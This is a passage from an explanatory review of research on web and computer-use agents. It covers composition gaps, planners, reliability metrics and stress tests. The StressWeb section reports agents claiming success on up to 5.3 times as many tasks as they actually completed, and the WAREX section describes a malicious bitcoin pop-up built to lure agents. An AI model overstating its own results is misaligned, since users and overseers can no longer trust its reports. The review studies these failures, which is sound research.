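Furuta and colleagues also averaged the success rates of five agents (WebGUM, HTML-T5, RCI, AdaPlanner and Synapse) on each of the 50 combined tasks and correlated the averages with features of the tasks. A correlation, R, of 1 or −1 would mean that a feature and the averages fall exactly on a straight line, and 0 would mean that they have no linear relationship.

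| Feature of the combined task | Correlation with success |
|---|---|
| Product of the agents' success rates on the parts | 0.691 |
| Length of the instruction | −0.579 |
| Depth of the HTML | −0.433 |

The product of the success rates, the baseline for the composition gap, accounts for nearly half of the variation in success between tasks (0.691² ≈ 0.48), so combinations of harder parts did tend to be harder. But this correlation only means that the product ranks the tasks fairly well. Success can rise and fall with the product while staying far below it on every task, which is roughly what happened here.

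Every agent that the researchers examined separately succeeded less often on tasks with longer instructions. It is hard to say whether the length itself was the problem, because requests with more parts usually have longer instructions too. An experimenter could separate the two by adding words that don't change the task or its number of parts.

The depth of the HTML, meaning the number of levels of nested elements, predicted failure better than its total length or number of elements did. Furuta and colleagues suggest that when a deeply nested page is turned into a single stretch of text, elements that belong together can end up far apart, which makes it harder for the model to plan. This explanation is a guess, and the correlation is the weakest of the three. If the explanation is correct, it applies to agents that read raw HTML but perhaps not to those that work from screenshots.

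People's success rates on the individual tasks predicted agents' success on the combined tasks less well than the agents' own rates did. A company therefore cannot rely on its staff's sense of which requests will be difficult for an agent.

### How much of the drop is due to the joining?

The prompted agents were less prepared for the combined tasks, as well as less familiar with them. On single MiniWoB tasks, each agent had examples of the task it was attempting. On combined tasks, RCI received examples of the first two parts at most, even when there were eight. Synapse received examples of only one part, because its preparation differs too much between tasks for the researchers to merge two sets. They ran it once with the examples for the first part and once with those for the second, and counted the better result for each combined task. AdaPlanner had no examples for some combined tasks.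 Part of the fall from 94.0% to 24.9% must therefore reflect missing or unsuitable examples. A useful control would be to give each agent a single task with the examples for a different one and measure how far its success rate falls when no tasks are combined.

For the 20 tasks with two easy parts, Furuta and colleagues also gave RCI two worked examples of the exact combination it was about to attempt. These examples raised its success rate from 71.5% to 82.9% with GPT-4 and from 46.9% to 56.8% with GPT-3.5, so the tasks were clearly feasible.

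How much the special examples helped depends on the model. With GPT-4, RCI completed 94.0% of single tasks, so we would expect it to complete about 88% of two-part tasks (94% × 94%). It fell about 17 points short of that without the special examples, and adding them recovered 11 points. With GPT-3.5, it fell about 35 points short of the rate expected for that model, and the examples recovered only 10. These figures are rough because they again use averages over all of MiniWoB. They suggest that a lack of preparation explains most of the shortfall on two-part tasks for GPT-4, but not for GPT-3.5.

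Even with the special examples, reversing the order reduced RCI's success rate with GPT-4 from 82.9% to 71.8%. Preparing an agent for a combination of tasks does not prepare it for every wording of the request, which supports the researchers' decision to test agents unprepared. A developer could add reversed examples too, but users would soon word requests in ways that those examples don't cover.

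The finetuned agents are better evidence that joining tasks lowers performance, because they had practised every part. But each of their training pages contained only one task, so a page with three tasks was new to them in length and structure, regardless of the instruction. The 36-point gap of HTML-T5++ therefore combines difficulty in following a joined instruction with difficulty in finding the right element on an unfamiliar page. Both problems would affect a product, but they call for different training data.

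Furuta and colleagues suspect that finetuning has a general advantage over prompting in compositional problems. To test this, they had models join the last letters of a list of words. A finetuned model with 11 billion parameters averaged 76% correct over lists of 2 to 12 words, against 44% for a prompted model almost 50 times its size. The comparison was uneven, because the finetuned model was trained on 2,000 examples for each length from two to eight words, while the prompted model was given four examples. The finetuned model also did better on lists of more than eight words, but its accuracy fell from 96% with eight words to 47% with ten and 5% with twelve. Finetuning seems to have taught it to handle the lengths it was trained on and slightly longer ones. That would be a problem for a web agent, because its users decide how long their requests are.

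CompWoB uses toy web pages, and it is unclear whether this makes its results too optimistic or too pessimistic. The parts of most CompWoB tasks are unrelated. A password does not depend on which checkboxes the agent ticked, whereas in the Lyon request the arrival time determines which night to book. Real requests are harder in that the agent must carry information from one part to the next, which CompWoB mostly does not require. But real websites also guide the agent. On a hotel site, the payment form appears only after the customer has chosen a room, and an error message appears if a required field is empty. In CompWoB, an agent that skips a step gets no warning and fails the task. The ability to notice and respond to error messages would therefore help an agent more on a real site than in CompWoB.

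The instructions are artificial too, since they come from templates, give every value exactly, and leave nothing for the agent to infer. The results therefore cannot show how precise a user has to be, except that these agents were sensitive to order even when a request was complete and unambiguous. Furuta and colleagues worry that users would have to word their requests carefully to suit the agent. Their experiment supports that worry for one kind of rewording and for models from 2023.

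These objections don't affect the result for HTML-T5++ on the bank-style login page, where the agent succeeded every time on each of three parts but failed all 100 attempts at the three together. One such case is enough to refute the assumption that an agent that can do the parts can do the whole. We can't tell from the 2023 figures how often this happens with newer models.

When Li and colleagues put several questions into one prompt in 2026, they found losses on almost every set of questions they tried. The models rarely ran out of space for their answers, and the researchers' software could nearly always read the answers, so they ruled out both problems as explanations. The main exception was a set of competition mathematics problems, which the software often failed to read because the model had returned fewer answers than there were questions. Those missing answers resemble the skipped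 steps in CompWoB, although no web pages were involved. However, the two sets without losses need little reasoning. Ticking a box or typing a given password needs hardly any, so a current model might complete most of CompWoB and still fail at the Lyon request, where it has to work out which night to book.

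## Experiments on combined tasks with newer models and training methods

On CompWoB, agents built on models from 2023 failed at most combinations of tasks they could do individually. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 test whether newer models still fail at such combinations, and which changes to an agent or its training help. Most of these experiments use small models, which researchers have the resources to retrain. Their results probably overstate the problem for commercial products, because on the long web tasks of *Odysseys* (2026), open-weight models (those anyone can download) scored well below Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

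### Up to eight tasks on one page

*Learning Simple Test-Time Environments for LLM Web Agents* extends CompWoB with a program that joins ten kinds of base task, such as logging in, ticking checkboxes, reading a table and entering a time. The extended benchmark, CompWoB+, has 100 tasks at each length from three to eight components and keeps the original scoring rules. In results from August 2026, as tasks grew from three components to eight, the success rate fell from 85% to 19% for Qwen3-8B and from 97% to 46% for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

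Success rates inevitably fall somewhat as tasks combine more components, because every component must succeed. If three components all succeed 85% of the time, each succeeds about 94.7% of the time, and eight should all succeed about 65% of the time (0.947⁸). The same calculation gives 92% for GPT-4o-mini. Both models scored about 46 points below these estimates, a larger composition gap than the 36 points for HTML-T5++ on shorter tasks.

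This prediction treats all components as equally hard. If a single base task instead caused all of Qwen3-8B's failures, and no base task appeared twice on a page, the hard one would be on 30% of the pages with three components and 80% of those with eight. Qwen3-8B would have to fail it half the time to score 85% at three components, and would then score 60% at eight. Even this extreme case explains only about five of the missing 46 points. But there were just ten different combinations at each length, so a few unusually hard ones could have shifted the results by more.

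As with CompWoB, the effect of a longer instruction is hard to separate from that of a more crowded page. The model also generates all its actions in one response, so it gets no feedback between actions that could reveal an error.

### Chains of tasks for frontier models

*ChainWorld* (Siu, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested much stronger models: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi 2.5. The researchers joined tasks from OSWorld into 347 chains of two to four tasks. A program checked that each task could still run after the previous ones, for example that no earlier task had destroyed a file that a later one needed. A language model then rejected chains that could not plausibly come from one user. The set-up or the software caused only 3% of the failures that the researchers classified.

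No model completed more than 31% of the chains. An agent that completed two-thirds of the single tasks, and did no worse on them when they were joined, would score about the same. The composition gap therefore depends on how often each model completes these particular tasks alone. Siu and colleagues show GPT-5.5's published OSWorld score only for context, because it also covers tasks that appear in no chain. Their results show that frontier models of mid-2026 were unreliable on short chains, but not how much of the loss came from joining the tasks.

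They also presented each chain both as a single prompt with all the tasks and as one task at a time. GPT-5.5, Opus 4.7 and Kimi 2.5 completed more chains when they received the tasks one at a time, while Gemini did poorly both ways. The scoring somewhat favoured the one-at-a-time version, because each task was checked as soon as the agent finished it, so the agent could spoil that work later without losing credit. With a single prompt, all the tasks had to be correct at the end.

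The agents also failed differently in the two versions. With a single prompt, most failures were precision errors in the files they produced. When the tasks arrived separately, the agents more often made only fragmentary progress or stopped engaging with the later tasks.

Other tests of frontier models show a similar difference between doing most of a task and finishing it, although their whole-task scores alone do not give a composition gap. In *MyPCBench* (2026), which has 184 tasks on a simulated personal computer, Claude Opus 4.6 earned 81.8% of the rubric points but completed only 55.4% of the tasks perfectly. GPT-5.5 perfectly completed 29.3% of all tasks and 4.5% of those that involved seven or more apps. On *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 finished 20–24% of the tasks that take less than 45 minutes, but no model finished more than 10% of those that take 137 to 163 minutes.

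### Splitting the page as well as the request

The remedy that the CompWoB+ researchers tested is called test-time environment decomposition (TTED). "Test-time" means that the agent learns while it works on its tasks, without anyone supplying the right answers. An ordinary planner divides the request into steps but leaves the agent facing the whole page. TTED also divides the page, in four steps:

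1. The model reads the request, the page and its own history. It states one sub-goal and copies out the part of the page that matters for it.
2. It proposes an action from the sub-goal, that fragment of the page and its history, without the rest of the page.
3. It scores the sub-goal and the fragment from 0 to 5 and judges whether the action is correct. If the result is not good enough, it tries again, up to a fixed number of times.
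4. It adds a short summary of the accepted action to its history.

On CompWoB+, the software can test a proposed action by running it on a copy of the page fragment. One request was to copy a country from a table into a text field, click "Download" and select an option. The model's first attempt began by clicking the table cell. The test showed that this click had no effect, so the model left it out of the second attempt. It then received its successful attempts as worked examples and wrote the actions for the full page.

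With TTED, success at eight components rose to 61% for Qwen3-8B and 88% for GPT-4o-mini, close to the predicted 65% and 92%. The larger Qwen3-14B reached 78%. The models could evidently do most of the parts they had been getting wrong. But TTED did not quite close the gap, because trying and retrying an action also improves success on a single component, and the predictions come from runs that did not allow this.

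Shops don't provide copies of their websites on which agents can practise purchases. For WebArena, the researchers therefore used the model's assessments of its own attempts as rewards in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's parameters to make highly rewarded outputs more likely. Qwen3-8B practised on the benchmark without seeing the answers, and its success rate on 561 tasks rose from 12.1% to 21.0%. Without decomposition, the same training gave 12.5%, and even reinforcement learning with the correct outcomes gave only 14.8%. The trained model also improved from 18.2% to 22.7% on WorkArena, a set of office tasks on which it had not practised.

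These gains are much smaller than those on CompWoB+, and they may shrink further as models improve. Qwen3-14B's score on WebArena rose from 19.3% to 22.5%, which could be due to chance. GPT-5.5 scores 67.3% without TTED on a closely related version of the benchmark. The CompWoB+ pages also have clear boundaries between their parts because a program assembled them, whereas on an ordinary website the model has to find the boundaries itself.

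Some of the WebArena runs show how a crowded page can mislead a small model. One task asked how many commits (saved changes to code) someone named Eric had made on a certain day. Without TTED, the agent mistook the "2,320 Commits" link for plain text and declared the task infeasible. With TTED, it clicked the link. In another run, before training, the agent searched a long customer table for a phone number and wrongly matched it to a row that contained a different number. After training, it used the search box.

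The agent sometimes failed even when it had split a task into sub-goals correctly. When asked for a shop's most popular search term, it found the answer, "hollister", but had worded its sub-goal as extracting the term from a table. It had no "extract" action, so it clicked on the word instead of reporting it.

### Practising single skills

If failures multiply across the parts of a task, practising the parts should improve the whole efficiently. To test this, Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues (*Back to Basics*, October 2026) built MiniWeb, a set of 65 linked imitation websites with 369 tasks. Each task consists of one or more of 37 reusable skills, such as filtering a list with a slider or editing a spreadsheet cell.

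In the first experiment on MiniWeb, ten small untrained agents succeeded on an average of 62% of the one-skill tasks. Their success on tasks with n skills stayed within 3.8 points of 0.62ⁿ at every length, so MiniWeb shows hardly any composition gap, in contrast to CompWoB+. One reason may be that a multi-page site presents the skills one after another. The test is also not very sensitive. For a task with four skills, the formula predicts only 15% success, so a shortfall of 3.8 points would mean that the agents lost a quarter of their expected successes.

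The researchers then had language models produce 3,128 demonstrations of single skills, at about four cents each. They kept a demonstration only if a check failed before the actions and passed afterwards. With these they trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, and tested it on websites that it had not seen in training. Its success on single-skill tasks rose from 55.3% to 80.3%. For a task with three skills, multiplying those rates predicts an increase from 17% to 52%. But success on full tasks hardly changed, and on three other benchmarks it fell:

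| Agent built on Qwen3.5-4B | MiniWeb, full tasks | WebArena-Lite | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 38.7% | 27.1% | 45.5% | 17.9% |
| Trained on single skills | 39.2% | 20.3% | 32.8% | 8.6% |
| Planner, untrained executor | 45.2% | 30.7% | 59.9% | 21.8% |
| Planner, trained executor | 58.1% | 36.4% | 65.5% | 33.9% |

The trained agent often stopped after using one skill, because nearly all its practice runs had ended there. Preventing it from stopping early did not help by itself. It had also practised on instructions that named the skill to use, whereas real users name only the result they want.

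The last two rows of the table add a planner, which is the same base model without the training. The planner sees the page but cannot act on it. It gives one short instruction at a time to an executor, which can take up to 15 actions and then reports what it did and whether the page changed. The planner uses the report to choose the next instruction. Pham-Dinh and colleagues call the version with the trained executor MiniWebAgent.

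On MiniWeb, the training alone added 0.5 points and the planner alone added 6.5, but together they added 19.4. The trained agent already had the skills but needed the planner to use them in sequence. On tasks requiring three or more skills, success rose from 14.5% to 33.3%. With only 62 full tasks, the planner's 6.5-point gain could be due to chance, but the further gain from the trained executor is statistically significant. An executor trained on the same amount of full-task data reached only 47.8% with the planner. Pham-Dinh and colleagues did not test frontier agents, which may already plan well enough to benefit less.

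### Phone agents that receive one part at a time

Guo, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic-to-Compositional Generalization for Mobile Agents with A New Benchmark and Scheduling System*, measured how much a perfect planner could help. Their benchmark, UI-NEXUS, consists of 100 templates for combined tasks on phone apps. For some of the tasks, they compared agents that received the whole request with agents that received subtasks which the researchers had written by hand:

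| Agent | Whole request | Subtasks by hand |
|---|---|---|
| M3A | 57% | 80% |
| Mobile-Agent-v2 | 34% | 46% |
| Mobile-Agent-E | 31% | 46% |
| UI-TARS-7B | 11% | 60% |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 3% | 6% |

The first three agents use GPT-4o, and the other two are small models trained to operate screens. UI-TARS gained the most, 49 points, because it could use the apps but could not keep track of a long request. OS-Atlas often failed to detect that it had finished a subtask, so it did badly either way.

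The hand-made subtasks helped most when one part of a task needed information from another. On those tasks UI-TARS rose from 13% to 80%, compared with a rise from 10% to 45% when the parts were independent. But the subtasks already contained the information that the agent would otherwise have had to carry from one part to the next. For example, the subtask "find a hotel in Lyon for 4 October" includes details that the agent would otherwise have had to take from an earlier train search.

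Guo and colleagues then automated the splitting. Their scheduler, AGENT-NEXUS, uses GPT-4o to issue one self-contained subtask at a time. It stores what the phone agent finds and revises the remaining subtasks accordingly. M3A's success rate was 57% without splitting, 77% with the scheduler and 80% with subtasks written by hand. The researchers report that the scheduler achieved 88% of the gain from handwritten subtasks for M3A and 76% for UI-TARS. The UI-TARS figure looks too low because it rests on an overall success rate of 49%, which is below the agent's scores on both kinds of task that make up the total (50% and 73%). M3A took about 28% more time per step with the scheduler.

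### Making tasks longer on purpose

In most benchmarks, long tasks also differ from short ones in subject and difficulty. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tried to vary only length. For the web part of their benchmark, HORIZON, they selected WebArena tasks that GPT-5-mini had completed in a baseline run and joined them into requests with more and more parts. GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet then attempted the requests, with three runs at each length.

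Agents did fairly well on the web tasks at first, but abruptly began failing nearly all of them after very few had been joined, sooner than on command-line or database tasks. Part of the drop may have nothing to do with joining. An agent that completes a task once may fail it the next time, so a single successful run is weak evidence that GPT-5-mini could reliably do the individual tasks. Li and colleagues had required three correct answers in their experiment with several questions in one prompt.

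One HORIZON request was to put a laundry detergent on a wish list and find the total of the latest cancelled order. The agent added the detergent, opened the order history and found the total, $365.42. It then decided it still had to add a detergent and began searching again. In another run, an agent found the same total but kept leaving the page to browse video games until it reached its limit of 60 steps.

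Wang and colleagues had a language model classify more than 3,100 failed runs from the web, command-line, database and robot-arm tasks. They attribute 72.5% of the failures to how the agent carried out the task, including bad plans, misread instructions, unnoticed changes on the page and mistakes built on earlier mistakes. They attribute the other 27.5% to limits of the agent's design, such as lost information, forgotten constraints and false assumptions. Dividing a task into steps badly was among the most important causes.

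These percentages are approximate. On 40 runs, the classifier agreed well with one human expert (κ = 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), but two experts agreed less well with each other (κ = 0.61). A run can also fit several categories. For example, an agent that forgets the 150-euro limit will make a bad plan as a result, and deciding which of the two to call the cause is partly subjective.

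### Training on recombined services

*CompoWorld* (2026) describes how the AllSpark research team trained a model directly on joined tasks. The team built 448 imitation services, such as email, calendars and databases, with a total of 10,130 tools. The agent calls these tools by name and never sees a web page. A typical training task links five services, so that the input for one has to come from another. The agent must also return to at least one service because a value it read earlier has gone out of date. In the Lyon request, a train delay would likewise make the agent's first reading of the arrival time useless.

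Training Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on 3,000 successful runs, followed by reinforcement learning on 1,000 more tasks, raised its average performance on eight benchmarks by 9.17 points. On AutomationBench, which tests business tasks across several applications, its success rate rose from 10.3% to 32.3%, above GPT-5.4 (27.7%) and Claude Opus 4.6 (25.5%). Qwen3.8-27B, a newer and smaller model, scored 38.5% without this training, so a better base model can help as much.

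In a more informative comparison with equal amounts of data, the team trained one copy of the model on 1,000 runs that each used a single service and another on 1,000 runs that combined services. On AutomationBench, the single-service copy scored 12.8% and the combined-service copy scored 33.3%. On a test of customer support for a bank, they scored 9.6% and 17.5%, while the untrained model scored 10.7%, slightly above the single-service copy. The combined tasks were also more complex, so some of their advantage may come from their difficulty rather than from combining services.

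Despite an apparent conflict, this result is broadly consistent with the MiniWeb results. In both studies, training on separate parts of a task did little to help a model that had to combine them itself. For Pham-Dinh and colleagues, such training helped only once a planner combined the parts. The AllSpark model had no separate planner and learned from examples of combined tasks.

The reinforcement learning concentrated on requirements that the model often missed. The team gave requirement *j* the weight

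wⱼ = 0.01 + (1 − pⱼ)

where pⱼ is the share of the model's attempts that meet the requirement. If seven of eight attempts book the right night but only one sends the confirmation, sending it carries more than six times the weight. This stage added only 1.2 points on average, so most of the improvement came from the successful runs in the first stage. The finished model earned an average of 72.7% in partial credit across the six business areas of AutomationBench, but completed only 32.3% of the tasks.

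### Planning, execution or crowded pages?

Crowded pages contribute to the failures, but they are probably not the main cause. Removing TTED's sub-goals while keeping the narrowed page cut success on WebArena from 21.0% to 12.4%, no better than removing both. Removing the narrowing while keeping the sub-goals cut it to 15.0%. A smaller page seems to help only when the agent knows what to look for on it. The AllSpark model also left most of its tasks unfinished, even though it had no pages to read. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5's score fell by 31 points as tasks grew from one turn to seven and by 16 points as the number of available tools grew from one to seven, so keeping a sequence of steps in order was apparently harder than choosing among more options.

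The evidence suggests that small and older models struggle with combined tasks mainly because they plan poorly. Planning here includes dividing the request, tracking which parts are finished and passing results from one part to the next. UI-TARS gained 49 points when people did this planning for it, without any change in its ability to operate a phone.

Poor planning cannot fully explain why stronger models fail. When Siu and colleagues revealed the tasks one at a time, the models did not have to divide a combined task themselves, yet even the best failed more than two-thirds of the chains. Their frequent precision errors suggest that execution remains a serious limit. Small models also have trouble with execution. On MiniWeb, none of the ten untrained agents succeeded on more than 24% of the tasks that required dragging, such as moving a slider. In 72% of those failures, the agent found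 the right slider or drawing area but got the movement or the next step wrong.

The experiments with AGENT-NEXUS and MiniWebAgent suggest that software can do much of the work of splitting combined tasks into steps, which users would otherwise do by hand. A user should not have to send six messages just because the agent fails to keep track of the steps. But a planner cannot supply anything that the user left out of the request.

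Splitting a request can also help the user catch mistakes, however well the agent plans. A traveller who first asks for the arrival time and a shortlist of hotels, then requests the booking in a second message, sees the dates before paying. An automatic planner that carries out all six parts without stopping to ask removes that chance to catch a mistake.

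## Experiments that vary the wording, the website or the run

An agent that books the right hotel in Lyon in October should be able to do the same in November, even if the traveller words the request differently or a button on the hotel site has moved. To test this, researchers keep the task fixed and either run it again, reword the request, or alter the website.

### The same task five times

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the newest from May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web searches, files and calculations. In τ-bench, the agent works for an airline and changes bookings or issues refunds for a simulated customer. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks, because an earlier check had found errors in the other 24.

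On τ-bench the agent calls functions that read and change the airline's database, and on GAIA it calls search and browsing tools and returns a short answer. Neither benchmark tests whether the agent can find and click the right button in a browser, so the results concern how models handle instructions and plan their work.

Each model attempted each task five times under identical conditions. For T tasks, outcome consistency is

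C = (1/T) × Σ (2pₜ − 1)²

where pₜ is the share of runs of task t that succeed. A task scores 1 if all five runs end the same way, even if they all fail. With four successes it scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36, and with three it scores 0.04.

Suppose two agents attempt ten tasks five times each, and both succeed in 60% of runs. The first always completes the same six tasks and fails the other four, so its consistency is 1. The second completes every task in three runs out of five, so its consistency is 0.04. A user can learn which tasks to give the first agent but has to check every result from the second.

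Rabanser and colleagues found low outcome consistency in all 15 models. Agents that could complete a task often failed it on another attempt, and newer models were not dependably better on both benchmarks. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so, possibly because a larger model can find more ways to approach a task. The agents tended to choose similar kinds of action each time but in a different order. That is harmless when an agent is comparing two hotels, but not if it sometimes books before reading the cancellation terms.

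Commercial products may be less consistent than these results suggest, because the researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero where the model allowed it. The remaining variation came from other sources, such as rounding differences when a server processes many requests at once. Five runs also give only a rough estimate of consistency. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task is as inconsistent as possible, but it would score 0.2 on average instead of 0.

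### The same request in other words

To measure prompt robustness, Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o write five new versions of each request in the way people really type, with abbreviations, typing errors, self-corrections and unfinished sentences. They cap the ratio of the two success rates at 1:

R = min(success rate on reworded requests / success rate on originals, 1)

Because both rates are averages, gains on some requests can hide losses on others. If an agent completes requests 1 to 7 in the original wording and requests 4 to 10 in the new wording, R is 1 even though the result changed for six of the ten requests.

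Rewording requests still considerably reduced many models' performance, although the latest ones were generally somewhat less affected. Most leading models lost little on τ-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that this is because an airline's database, as in τ-bench, offers only a few valid actions, so an agent that slightly misreads a request will often still choose the right one, whereas on the open web the same misreading can start a completely different search. If they are right, rewording should affect a web agent more while it looks for a hotel than once it reaches the booking form.

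The new versions did not always match the original's difficulty. One published example asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A reworded version asks for the population of Paris, so the agent no longer has to work out which city is meant. Easier versions like this could make rewording seem less harmful than it is.

Most models coped well with technical faults and with changes in data format, such as a departure time of "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00:00". Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that models handle real failures better than a rephrased sentence. But their fault test seems to have been milder than its 20% fault rate suggests. The software triggered a fault, such as a timeout or server error, in 20% of the agent's calls to its tools. According to the published pseudocode, the software then retried the call up to three times,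 with success probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail in 10.5% of cases (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so the agent would have received a fault in about 2% of its calls. With 20 calls per task, the agent would have seen no faults in about two-thirds of the tasks.

### Whether better models make the measurement redundant

Rabanser and colleagues combine consistency, robustness and predictability into one reliability score. To measure predictability, they have the agent rate its confidence in its answer from 0 to 100 after finishing, then check how well the rating matches the result. Over 24 months of model releases, success rates rose steadily but the reliability score rose only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA.

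Recent models, especially Claude models, had more realistic average confidence. But on τ-bench, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 gave confidence ratings that helped at all to identify failed tasks. The researchers left safety out of the combined score because an average could hide a rare but serious harm. The newest models broke fewer of the airline's rules, and their most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

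Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs to be measured separately from capability because current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and researchers keep making harder tasks as models improve. Until models succeed almost every time, two with the same success rate can fail in very different ways. One objection is that a sufficiently capable model will also be reliable. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a perfect model, which is always consistent and can truthfully state full confidence every time.

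Their formula partly supports the objection. If an agent's average success rate is a, its consistency cannot be lower than (2a − 1)². This minimum rises from 0.04 at 60% success to 0.81 at 95%, so an agent that is capable enough must also be consistent. Yet even at 95% success, differences in consistency can matter. An agent that always fails the same 5% of its tasks will complete the other 95% five times in a row, whereas an agent with a 5% chance of failing each attempt at any task will do so for only about 77% of them (0.95⁵).

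### Randomness, ambiguity and changing plans

In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (April 2026), Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues investigated why an agent that succeeds at a task once can fail at it the next time. Their agents had to click and type to complete 361 OSWorld tasks on a desktop computer with a browser and office software. In ten attempts at each task, an agent built on GPT-5 succeeded at least once on about 78% of tasks but every time on only about 36%.

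In the main experiments, the researchers ran each task three times and tested three possible causes: randomness during the run, ambiguity in the request, and changes in the agent's plan. These are the results for the stronger models:

| Condition | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average success in a single run | 57.6% | 70.2% | 50.8% |
| Success in all three runs | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
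| All three, with cosmetic changes to the desktop | 41.6% | 55.7% | 35.5% |
| All three, with a clarified request | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
| All three, clarified and with a plan refined twice | 65.1% | 66.2% | 42.4% |

With the same 57.6% chance of success on every task, GPT-5 would have succeeded three times in a row on 19% of them. It actually did so on 45.4%, which means it was dependable on many tasks and inconsistent mainly on the rest.

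To remove the models' own randomness, the researchers made three smaller models always choose their most likely output. The share of tasks completed in all three runs rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for a small Qwen model. None became fully repeatable, so some of the variation must have come from the computer environment. Making the agent reuse one plan, written before its first attempt, did not consistently help either.

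The cosmetic changes were to the wallpaper, icons, cursor size, dock position and time zone. They lowered Claude's score by 5.5 points, the only statistically significant drop among the three models. A person would hardly notice most of these changes, although a new time zone could matter in a task that involves dates.

In the test of ambiguity, a language model rewrote each request to include what the checking program tested for. GPT-5 gained the most, 12.2 points. Some of the original requests were ambiguous. For example, when asked to add a note to a slide, Kimi added a comment, but the program checked for speaker notes.

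Other rewrites compensated for flaws in the test. One request was for five addresses, but the clarified version changed this to three because a faulty checking program accepted only three. In another task, the user wanted to turn off "Dim screen when inactive". Claude did so but failed because the program checked a different setting. A real user would probably have been satisfied. The 12.2 points therefore overstate how much GPT-5 would gain from clearer requests in ordinary use.

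The researchers also let agents retry up to five times. Kimi completed 49.6% of tasks in all three runs when it learned only that an attempt had failed, and 63.4% when a simulated user explained what was wrong. The simulated user could see the checking results, which real users cannot, but a traveller who sees the wrong date on a booking can give similar feedback.

Plans drawn from earlier successes and failures improved GPT-5 by another 7.5 points and Kimi by 4.2, but did not help Claude. The researchers told the software which earlier runs had succeeded, so an agent that has to judge its own runs might gain less. No single cause explains the inconsistency of all three models. Unclear requests mattered most for GPT-5, while Claude was about as sensitive to the appearance of the desktop as to the clarity of the request.

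### Pages that look or behave differently

In *StressWeb*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered the websites but not the requests. They generated ten sites, including a shop, a restaurant booking service and an email service, and wrote 149 tasks. Eight models from 2025 attempted every task on the normal site and on six altered versions. The score is the share of checkpoints passed, such as reaching the right page or filling in a required field, so an unfinished task can earn partial credit.

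| Version of the site | Average score |
|---|---|
| Normal | 54% |
| Hidden, decoy or fragmented elements in the page's code | 50% |
| Text resized, elements rotated or moved | 46% |
| Clicks and typing sometimes have no effect | 46% |
| Pop-ups interrupt the task | 43% |
| Some buttons need a double click, and the page says so | 31% |
| Some buttons need a double click, and the page does not say so | 26% |

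Changing how a page looked hurt the agents' performance much less than changing how it worked. When a button needed a double click and a single click only selected it, the agents often kept repeating the single click without trying anything else. At least 96% of runs on the two double-click versions contained consecutive identical actions, and one agent repeated the same action 92 times. A written explanation on the page recovered only five points. The worked examples in the agents' prompt showed clicks, typing and keyboard shortcuts but no double click, which may have made the new rule harder to discover.

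Agents also became worse at judging whether they had finished. On the double-click sites, they reported success on up to 5.3 times as many tasks as they completed.

The graduate students who served as a human baseline completed every task on every version. They averaged 7.0 steps on the normal sites and 7.7 with unexplained double clicks, while the agents averaged about 62 and 91. The agents' average with double clicks was close to the limit of 100 steps, so some may have run out before they could recover. Because the agents also did poorly on the normal sites, StressWeb measures how much performance drops in agents that are already weak. A current agent that completes most of the normal tasks might lose a smaller share of its score.

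### Network faults and misleading pop-ups

Real websites also fail without any change to their design. *WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) introduces a tool that adds such failures to existing benchmarks. It intercepts the traffic between the agent and the website and changes selected pages before they reach the agent. Because the agent and the website need no modification, the tool also works with sites whose code the researchers cannot access.

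They tested three kinds of fault. In the first, the connection was slow and the agent received an error page. In the second, the server returned its standard code for an internal error. In the third, the page appeared but its JavaScript, the code that makes buttons and menus work, arrived ten seconds late, so some images or buttons were missing or broken. In each case, the right response was to reload the page, as most people would try to do.

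Kara and colleagues used 660 WebArena tasks, 112 tasks on replicated sites from the REAL benchmark, and 643 WebVoyager tasks on live sites. Most of the agents ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The faults significantly reduced the agents' success, which seems to conflict with Rabanser and colleagues' finding that agents coped well with faults. The difference in models may explain part of this, and so may the difference in faults. When a tool returns "timeout", the agent can see that something went wrong, and in the experiment by Rabanser and colleagues the software had usually already retried. When a page has loaded only partly, the agent has to infer from a missing button that it should reload.

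Agents can learn to recover from faults to some extent. In the journal version of *WAREX*, Kara, Faisal and Nath (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on recorded runs in which an agent recovered from a fault, and its recovery rate rose by 88.9%. This gain is relative, so it could mean a rise from 9% to 17% or from 45% to 85%.

Kara and colleagues also tested pop-ups. Agents typically dealt correctly with harmless ones that had a close button. The researchers then designed a malicious pop-up that offered free bitcoin and had a large green button leading to a harmful website, so an agent's mistake could cause harm beyond failing the task.

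### Fraudulent websites

In *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied what agents do when the whole website is a fraud. Real scam sites disappear quickly, and an agent on one could send money to criminals, so the researchers rebuilt 363 reported scam sites in 26 languages on their own computers, with simulated payments. They also rebuilt 53 legitimate sites to check that agents did not refuse every purchase.

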